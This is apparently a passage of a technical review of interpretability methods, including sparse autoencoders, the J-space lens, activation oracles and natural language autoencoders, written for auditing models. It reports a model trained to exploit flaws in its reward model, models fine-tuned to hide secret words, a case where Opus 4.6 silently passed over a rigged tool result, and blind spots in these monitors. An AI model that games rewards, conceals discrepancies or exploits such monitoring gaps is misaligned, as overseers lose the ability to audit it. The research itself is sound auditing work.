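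The same bias affects comparisons between networks. *Representational similarity analysis* measures the distance between a network's vectors for every pair of inputs, then correlates these distances with those from another network. High-variance features dominate the distances. In some of Lampinen and colleagues' comparisons, two networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to a network trained only on easy tasks. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance gave similar results.

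Giving every direction equal weight wouldn't solve this, because many directions contain only noise. In the two-feature network, all but two dimensions are irrelevant to the output. Interventions alone don't solve it either. Researchers usually choose what to intervene on with tools such as PCA, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, so they may confirm that every feature they found matters and still miss others that matter too. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a complete description of the network's behaviour and checking whether the known features account for all of it. This check would quickly expose the missing feature in the two-feature network, but nobody has a complete description of what a language model does.

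### More features than dimensions

PCA also can't return more directions than the vector has dimensions. A network may represent many more features than that if only a few are active at a time. This is called *superposition*, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studies it in small networks.

We can fit three features into two dimensions by giving them directions 120° apart:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

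If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the state is $v_1$. Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative values to zero gives the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so each active feature seems half as strong as it is. If all three are active with strength 1, the vectors cancel and the state is zero. Superposition therefore works well only when features rarely occur together.

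PCA can't find these features. If exactly one is active at a time and each is equally common, the variance is the same in every direction of the plane, so PCA has no basis for ranking one direction above another. We need a method that can return three directions for a two-dimensional state and that uses the fact that few features are active at once.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths, $a$, and the decoder uses that list to reconstruct the vector:

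$$a = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. In the original design, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i a_i.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, so that most strengths are zero for any given input. The directions have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise training could reduce the second penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. Some newer designs drop the second penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths.

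For the three features above, an encoder with weights $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ and no bias recovers the active feature, and a decoder with the same directions reconstructs the state.

An SAE for vectors of 4,096 numbers might have 65,536 features, with 50 active at a time. The feature vector has sixteen times as many coordinates as the original vector, but nearly all are zero. Specifying which 50 features are active takes about 586 bits, and storing their strengths at 16 bits each takes another 800. The total is about 2% of the bits needed to store the original vector at the same precision. Whatever the features don't capture is in the error, $h - \hat h$, which has no labels.

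The loss also determines which features are worth including. Suppose a feature has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and strength $s$ in the state. If the SAE gives it strength $a$, it contributes $(s-a)^2 + \lambda a$ to the loss. This is smallest at

$$a = \max(0,\; s - \lambda/2).$$

With $\lambda = 2$, a feature of strength 10 shrinks to 9, and a feature of strength 1 shrinks to zero. The loss doesn't depend on what later layers do with either feature. SAEs that keep the $k$ largest strengths don't shrink features this way, but their training still minimises squared error. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may therefore capture poorly the low-variance features that matter to the model's computation, though they didn't test this.

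### Errors in the list of features

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that much of the reconstruction error is predictable, so we can't safely ignore it as random noise. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its length. Larger SAEs also had high error in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. Some of the predictable error probably consists of features that the SAE hasn't learned. Even a small error can matter, as in the two-number example, where 1% of the variance determined the output. Researchers therefore also insert the reconstruction into the running model and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

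The features in the list can be misleading too. In *feature splitting*, an SAE has one feature for "day of the week", while a larger SAE trained on the same activations has one for each day. Both descriptions may be accurate, so the number of features partly reflects the chosen size of the SAE. Splitting can also hide structure, because a feature for "Monday" alone doesn't show that some models arrange the days in a circle. Lee and colleagues find that many papers justify SAEs by assuming that features are single directions, which the circle contradicts.

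*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose a model has one direction for words that start with S and a perpendicular one for the word "short", and both have strength 1 when the word is "short". An SAE with a separate feature for each direction incurs a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$ on that word. If its "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, that feature alone can reconstruct the state with strength $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The "starts with S" feature can then be zero for "short", although the model still represents the first letter.

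In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that seemed to track a word's first letter failed to activate on some words with that letter. An inactive SAE feature is therefore weak evidence that the property is absent. A feature labelled "deception" could likewise miss some cases of deception if more specific features activated instead.

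The features an SAE finds also depend on the random seed used to initialise its training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in this seed. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of them. There may be several good ways to divide up the same activations, so the unshared features aren't necessarily false. But a researcher who trains one SAE can't claim to have found the model's definitive set of features.

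### Labels and random networks

People or language models usually label an SAE feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Suppose a feature activates on 100,000 passages, and the twenty on which it activates most strongly are all French newspaper articles. The labels "French" and "newspaper" both fit those twenty, but it might be that neither fits the other 99,980. Probes have a similar problem, since more than one label can fit a probe's training data.

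Researchers can check a feature's label automatically by asking a language model to predict, from the label, which other passages activate the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this kind of test on Pythia models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They found that SAEs trained on models with random weights scored similarly to SAEs trained on the real models.

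Even a transformer with random weights gives different words different vectors, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word, and such a feature is easy to describe. The test measures how well a label predicts when a feature is active, not how abstract the feature is, so a feature for the word "the" and one for sarcasm can both get a perfect score. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model learned the feature in training. As with probes, showing that requires a comparison with random networks.

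### Comparisons with probes

If an SAE has isolated a concept in one feature, a classifier built on SAE features should need fewer examples than a probe that has to find the right direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by comparing probes on SAE features with ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, using 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tests included cases where training examples were scarce, one class was rare, some labels were wrong or the test data came from a different distribution.

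SAE probes outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement. Simpler methods gave similar results to SAE features in finding shortcuts and mislabelled examples.

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that poor results on classification don't count against using SAEs for discovery. This is a good reply to the comparison with probes, because training a probe requires labels for a concept, and someone who doesn't know what to look for won't have them. The other objections still apply to discovery. An SAE can miss weak features, and absorption can leave misleading gaps in the ones it finds. Its features are best treated as hypotheses to test with labelled data and interventions.

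### Directions that lead to words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, selected directions by their effect on the model's words instead of by variance. They worked at Anthropic and mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the Jacobian lens, whose matrix for each layer averages the effects of small changes on the final layer, at the same token and at later ones:

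$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The average covers token positions in 1,000 prompts. It is meant to separate a general tendency to mention a concept from the concept's particular role in one prompt. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix gives $W_U J_\ell$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. (With $J_\ell$ set to the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.)

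There are more of these directions than dimensions, so they may span the whole residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of weighted sums of at most $k$ of these directions, with no negative weights, where $k$ is usually 25 or less. The J-space part of a state is the vector in this set nearest to the state, and the rest of the state counts as outside the J-space.

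How much of a state lies outside the J-space depends partly on $k$. If the three directions at 120° were the only ones, the J-space for $k = 1$ would consist of three rays. The state $v_1 + v_2$ has length 1 and lies about 0.87 from the nearest ray, so most of it would be outside. With $k = 2$, the whole state would be inside.

In Claude's middle layers, about 25 directions were typically active, and they never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, writing with colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that 25 directions may represent fewer than 25 ideas, because several words can describe one thing. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six words were detectable at once across all the middle layers, and one or two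 in any single layer.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses this part of its state by swapping the amounts of two directions and leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. Claude normally answers 8 when given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

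They also split vectors representing whole concepts, found without the lens, into a J-space part and a remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part gave the intended result. In the first task, the model named an item from a category, and a swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In the second, which used questions like the one about the spider, a swap succeeded if the new answer was the most likely one.

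| Task | Variance in J-space part | Swap J-space part | Swap remainder | Swap remainder, J-space part held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step question | About 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The result in the first row is partly a consequence of the method, since the lens selects directions that affect which words the model says. The second row is better evidence because making "ant" more likely doesn't by itself make "6" more likely, and swaps of the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer. The last column suggests that the remainder affected the answer mostly by changing the J-space part in later layers. A small share of the variance can therefore account for most of a concept's effect on an answer.

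### What lies outside the J-space

The other 90% of the variance also affects what the model does. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations while it read the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence.

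Claude used line length in two tasks, but the lens detected it in only one. When Claude continued a text with lines of about the same length, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When Claude had to say how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. If information doesn't appear in the lens, it may therefore still be present in the model and in use.

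Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. The intervention impaired arithmetic less when the model could write out its steps.

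The results are mixed on whether recalling simple facts involves the J-space, though Anthropic writes in its summary of the research that it doesn't. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions held up under the intervention, but performance on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

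Most SAE features also lie outside the J-space, and these mainly concern syntax and bookkeeping, so an SAE trained on the same model can find features that the lens misses. The lens also gives little intelligible output in the first third of the layers. The researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the method fails there. They warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic enough to bypass the J-space, so monitoring the J-space would not be enough.

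Even inside the J-space, the lens can show only single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and if the lens shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", the output doesn't show how the model relates them.

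## Can a language model put activations into words?

A sentence can express how concepts are related, so several groups have trained language models to describe activation vectors in ordinary prose. These activation verbalizers are flexible, but they have billions of adjustable parameters, compared with a few thousand in a linear probe. As with other powerful probes, it is hard to tell how much of a verbalizer's description comes from the activations and how much comes from its own inference or training.

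### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* learns from questions whose answers the researchers know. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, take a copy of the model they want to study (the target) and fine-tune it to answer questions about the target's activations. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder token for each activation vector, and a question such as whether the text has a positive sentiment. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds the target's vectors at the placeholders. If $h_i$ is the oracle's own state at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ is the vector from the target, the new state is

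$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the one already there. The oracle can therefore take vectors from different layers, but it never receives their original lengths.

Activations don't come with labels, so the researchers take the answers to their training questions from the text that produced the activations. The training set has about a million examples. Some questions concern a chat model's instructions, and others ask for a yes or no about a property of the text, such as its sentiment or language. The largest group asks for up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

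Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether oracles could recover information that was not in the text. They used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word without stating it. They had trained the oracle using activations from only the original Gemma, so its weights couldn't contain the secrets. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On models that follow hidden instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. Simple methods that need no activations, such as making the model continue a sentence that begins "The secret is", outperformed the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret tested.

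### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's training can cover only what researchers are able to label. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that needs no labels, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer $V$ turns an activation vector $h$ into a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor $R$ receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the average squared error,

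$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big],$$

after rescaling every activation vector to length 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer outputs separate words, which an optimizer can't adjust by small amounts, so it learns by reinforcement. In the version for open models, it samples several descriptions of each vector, and training makes those with the lowest reconstruction error more probable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

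$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. At 0.75, a quarter of the squared error from guessing the average remains.

A 500-token description of an activation vector has to leave things out. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, it can carry at most 8,500 bits, about 13% of the capacity of a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each.

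The loss doesn't require the description to be in readable English, and in some early experiments the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and listed the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. This warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning rather than in a hidden code.

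### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they expected the activation to contain the answer. A grader tried to find the answer from the NLA's description alone. Scores improved during training, but sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so these scores mainly show that the descriptions convey information about the text.

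A more impressive case involves early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to a prompt written entirely in English. One prompt contained the word "vodka", but that word doesn't seem to have caused the Russian reply, because the descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian before it appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

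From this pattern, the researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training data into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched for such data and found it. This independently confirmed what the descriptions had suggested about the model's history, even though nobody had set up the verbalizer to look for it.

The researchers also used edited descriptions to steer the model. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Opus 4.6 tends to write a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the newline already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's state:

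$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

This worked about half the time, and the new rhyme was "mouse" as often as "house". Replacing the whole vector with one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer already known to matter for rhymes. Since the edited description contains the word "mouse", the added vector may simply have made that word more likely.

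Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. It gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered with a random vector. The edit didn't specify which number to output, so it must have acted on something earlier in the computation.

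However, it may not have reversed the model's view of the reward. Without the formula, Opus always gives an odd number, so a vector that only weakened the model's encoding of the formula would have had the same effect. Small changes to the prompt also alter the behaviour, which doesn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

### Useful and mostly false

The description of the carrot prompt also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives this as an example of hallucination. A *confabulation* is a claim in a generated description that its source doesn't support.

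Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many confabulations in the descriptions. Claims about the general theme of a text were more often true than claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, for example, a description correctly identified the subject but named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one.

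In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. The two studies used different models, warm-start summaries and judges, so each result could hold for its own models. Lek and colleagues also report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between the FVE and an index of confabulation. These correlations are less informative than they look, because half of the index measures bad writing and any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated.

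They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model acting as judge split each description into claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. But another judge that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

Picking one of ten candidates takes only about 3.3 bits, so the theme of a text will often be enough. A description that names the wrong Korean king still rules out nine continuations about football, cooking and tax law. Lek and colleagues tested finer details, which are harder, by pairing similar texts and writing a question with a different answer in each text, such as who lent a book to whom. Without a description, the judge gave the right answer a probability of 50%. Descriptions from after the warm start raised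 this to between 60% and 67%, and those from late in training raised it to between 68% and 82% (as a geometric mean).

False details can also help the reconstructor. Suppose the vector for a text about a Korean king is (0.8, 0.6, 0), where the first number encodes Korean history and the other two encode which king it is. If the description mentions only Korean history, the reconstructor's best prediction might be (1, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.40. If the description names a similar but wrong king, the prediction might be (0.8, 0.48, 0.36), with an error of 0.14. Naming the wrong king therefore gets a higher reward than naming no king. In a real example from Lek and colleagues, a singer's real name appeared in the text as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description included "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Both names are wrong, but they preserve the idea of a real name behind a stage name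 and even some of the spelling.

The forum post *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* tests how much the details matter. Its author trained an NLA for a 27-billion-weight Qwen model, and about 90% of the specific details in its output were unsupported. Swapping names, numbers and quotations for others of the same kind reduced the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the general themes reduced it by only 0.072. This is consistent with Anthropic's result about deleting claims, because a swap adds misleading information as well as removing what was there.

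The author then added a second reward for the share of named details that also occurred in the source text. That share rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE rose from 0.413 to 0.419. So at least in this model, with its rather low FVE, reconstruction didn't depend on the details being false. The new reward checks only for exact matches, and a verbalizer can also improve its score by naming fewer details.

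### Information that reconstruction doesn't reward

Lek and colleagues suggest changing the reconstruction task itself, because squared error ignores some kinds of information altogether. In their example, the activation is equally likely to be any of four vectors: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The reconstructor has to guess a vector $u$ of length 1. If $\mu$ is the average of the vectors that fit the description, the expected squared error is

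$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h-u\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,u\cdot\mu,$$

which is smallest when $u$ points along $\mu$, giving $2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert$. With no description, the average of the four vectors is zero, so every guess has an expected error of 2.

Reconstruction rewards information only if it changes the average of the vectors that remain possible. Suppose the verbalizer correctly describes the vector as horizontal. This rules out half of the possibilities, but the average of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is also zero, so the expected error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward. A description that narrows the options to (1, 0) and (0, 1) also gives one bit of information, but it lowers the expected error to 0.59.

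Lek and colleagues' method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the description and a noisy copy of the activation, $x = a h + b\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise that the reconstructor has to remove. Suppose the true vector is (1, 0), the noise is 0.6 times as strong as the signal ($b/a = 0.6$), and the noisy copy, divided by $a$, is (0.55, 0.5). This point is nearly as close to (0, 1) as to (1, 0), so without a description, (1, 0) has a probability of 51% and (0, 1) has 44%. The best estimate, (0.48, 0.41), lies between them and has a squared error of 0.44. If the description rules out the vertical vectors, the probability of (1, 0) rises to 96%, the estimate becomes (0.91, 0) and the error falls to 0.008, so the verbalizer now gets credit for writing "horizontal".

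A single noise level isn't enough. With almost no noise, the copy reveals the vector and the description is superfluous. With almost nothing but noise, the task turns back into ordinary reconstruction. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the error in predicting the noise over a wide range of levels:

$$\text{reward} = -\frac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\rVert^2\,d\lambda.$$

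Here $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise power ratio, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's prediction of the noise. In the four-vector example, the word "horizontal" increases the expected reward by about $\log 2$, which equals the one bit it conveys.

The table compares the methods. "Properties" is how accurately a judge, given only the description, answered questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense.

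| Target model | Training | True continuation picked | Properties | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anthropic's release | 98.0% | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Repeat of Anthropic's method | 97.6% | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 96.6% | 80.3% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Anthropic's release | 96.6% | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Repeat of Anthropic's method | 96.2% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
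| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 96.2% | 83.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Repeat of Anthropic's method | 96.0% | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 95.4% | 78.4% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions are about as useful as the others and contain fewer false claims, but most of their claims are still unsupported. The reduction in false claims is also largely unexplained. The four-vector example shows why the new reward captures more information, but not why a verbalizer would express it more truthfully. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can also favour unsupported wording.

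### Do the words come from the activation?

Even a true description may reveal nothing about the target's state, because the verbalizer might have recovered the input text from the activations and answered from that, or used facts from its own training. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ask whether verbalizers convey anything beyond what these two sources supply. They call information *privileged* if someone can get it by inspecting the target's internal state but not by prompting the target or reading its input.

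Li and colleagues began with questions that earlier work had used to evaluate verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses. A verbalizer fine-tuned to read activations from Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly on average. An ordinary copy of Llama that received the input text and no activations also scored 64%. For Ministral 8B, the text-only copy scored 68% and the verbalizer 61%. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from one layer's activations. Llama also answered about 64% correctly from these reconstructions. These benchmarks therefore can't show that a verbalizer has access to anything beyond the input.

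To separate the verbalizer's knowledge from the target's, Li and colleagues invented people and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. When the invented facts matched what a person's name would suggest, the verbalizer identified the country of origin 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and the verbalizer's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. When both the names and the facts were made up in the style of a fantasy novel, the verbalizer scored zero on all six kinds of question.

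Li and colleagues also reversed the situation, using a verbalizer that had learned the fantasy facts and a target that hadn't. The verbalizer gave the fantasy answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some guesses would match by luck, because each question had at most ten possible answers, so their argument that a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero is too strict. But the higher scores are difficult to explain by luck.

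Their verbalizers were trained more narrowly than Karvonen and colleagues' oracles, which did find secret words that existed only in the target's weights. The two results are compatible. "Moon" is a familiar word, so an oracle can recognise the concept when it is active in another model's state, whereas a verbalizer may be unable to name an invented food from a fantasy world because it has no corresponding concept.

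The same question arises for Anthropic's most practical test. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the model that scored its answers, and an automated auditor had to discover this motive. According to Anthropic, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% with other tools. But the researchers had built the verbalizer from a copy of the audited model, so the verbalizer's weights contained this motive too. This matters for claims about what the model was representing at a given moment, but not for an auditor who only wants to know whether the model has certain knowledge. There is some evidence that the activations contributed, since an NLA trained on a later layer produced descriptions of individual quirks but not of the motive behind them.

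The most direct test is to keep the words the same and change the internal state. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a report on the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released for Qwen3 models, does this with maths problems, some complete and others missing a necessary number. The researchers took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning about both kinds of problem. An oracle that read more than the words should have given different answers for the two kinds. It gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing information.

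That report attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to *text inversion*, in which the oracle recovers nearby words and paraphrases them. This is unsurprising, since about 600,000 of its million training examples trained it to recover nearby words. On questions about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. But when the researchers steered the target slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change while the target's output still looked normal. Oracles can therefore read something beyond the text, at least when someone has added a strong and simple signal. *Building better activation oracles*, a later attempt to improve their training, reports only marginal gains in capability.

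### Concepts that an oracle fails to name

An oracle can also miss information that is clearly present in the activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". They trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations, using the same questions for all of them. One would expect the oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be the best at discovering "leaf".

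Oracles were worst at naming a model's hidden word when they had been trained on a model with the same secret. In the clearest condition, where the models gave hints about their word and had no other fine-tuning data, these oracles named the word 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 94% for an oracle trained on the original Qwen. The activations clearly contained the word, because the other oracles could find it. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" gave a high probability to "moon" and a low one to "leaf", and the oracle trained on a model hiding "moon" did the opposite.

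Bersia and Gaintseva also found that linear probes could identify the hidden word from an oracle's own activations at layer 33, even when the oracle didn't output it. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 partly restored the answer. The oracle had apparently encoded the word but failed to pass it on to its output.

This may be explained by the training data. A word that is active in every state is never the answer to a question about the text, so training may teach the oracle to disregard it. The effect was smaller for models that refused to discuss their secret, and the experiments cover only one base model and five words. The result is still worrying for audits, because an auditor would naturally train an oracle on the suspect model, and a hidden goal that is always active is what the auditor wants to find.

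NLAs may have a related weakness. If part of the activation vector is the same in every state, the reconstructor can learn to add it without help from the description, so the verbalizer gets no reward for mentioning it. An oracle's or NLA's failure to mention a concept is therefore only weak evidence that the concept is absent, for much the same reasons that a failed probe is.

### Claims about the text and claims about the model's thinking

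Researchers can check a claim about the input by reading the input. Verbalizers are attractive for claims that can't be checked this way, such as that the model is planning a rhyme or suspects a trick. Anthropic's measurements of unspoken evaluation awareness depend on claims like these. The confabulation rates above don't measure how often such claims are wrong, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues analyze only claims about the input, and Lek and colleagues' judge skips claims about hidden computation and predictions of later text.

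The rate of false claims about the input is also a poor estimate of the rate of false claims about the model's state. A statement can be false about the text but true about the state. Before Opus 4.6 writes the second line of its poem, the poem contains no rabbit, but the model may already represent one. A text on Korean history might also activate, by association, a representation of a chronicle it never mentions. A statement can also be true about the text without coming from the state, if the verbalizer inferred it from the theme. A high rate of false claims about the input is a good reason to distrust the rest of a description, but it doesn't measure how much of the rest is wrong.

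The wording of a description is also not a guide to the model's internal state. For the warm start, Opus 4.5 wrote summaries of text snippets, with a prompt to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write in these terms from those summaries, which Opus 4.5 wrote without access to any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

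Researchers trust themes more than details, and they trust a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Recurring claims about the input were more often true. It isn't clear that the same holds for claims about the model's thinking, because a verbalizer that tends to mention deception regardless of the activations would also mention it at many tokens.

Evidence from another method is more convincing. In one test, the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes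 to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool call and influenced the answer more than the tool's 492 did.

The descriptions also referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model registering the mismatch. The attribution graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't test whether the model represented its answer as deceptive.

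## What do behavioural evaluations reveal about internal state?

A behavioural evaluation scores only what a model writes or does. The score depends on the model, the prompts, the scorer and the *harness*, the program that presents each task, carries information from one step to the next and executes the model's actions. Changing the prompts, scorer or harness can change the score even when the model's weights stay the same, so inferring the model's internal state from a score requires further assumptions.

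### How much a score can carry

If a test has 500 questions, each marked right or wrong, the score has 501 possible values and carries at most $\log_2 501 \approx 8.97$ bits. There are about $10^{107}$ ways to get exactly 400 questions right. Two models with that score may disagree on as many as 200 questions, for example if one misses only history questions and the other only chemistry questions. A list of which questions each model got right carries up to 500 bits per model and would show the difference.

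A perfect score leaves room for doubt too. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could plausibly still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. This estimate assumes the trials are independent. Running ten prompts 100 times each gives 1,000 trials, but if the outcome depends only on the prompt, only ten of them are independent, and the failure rate could be as high as about 26%.

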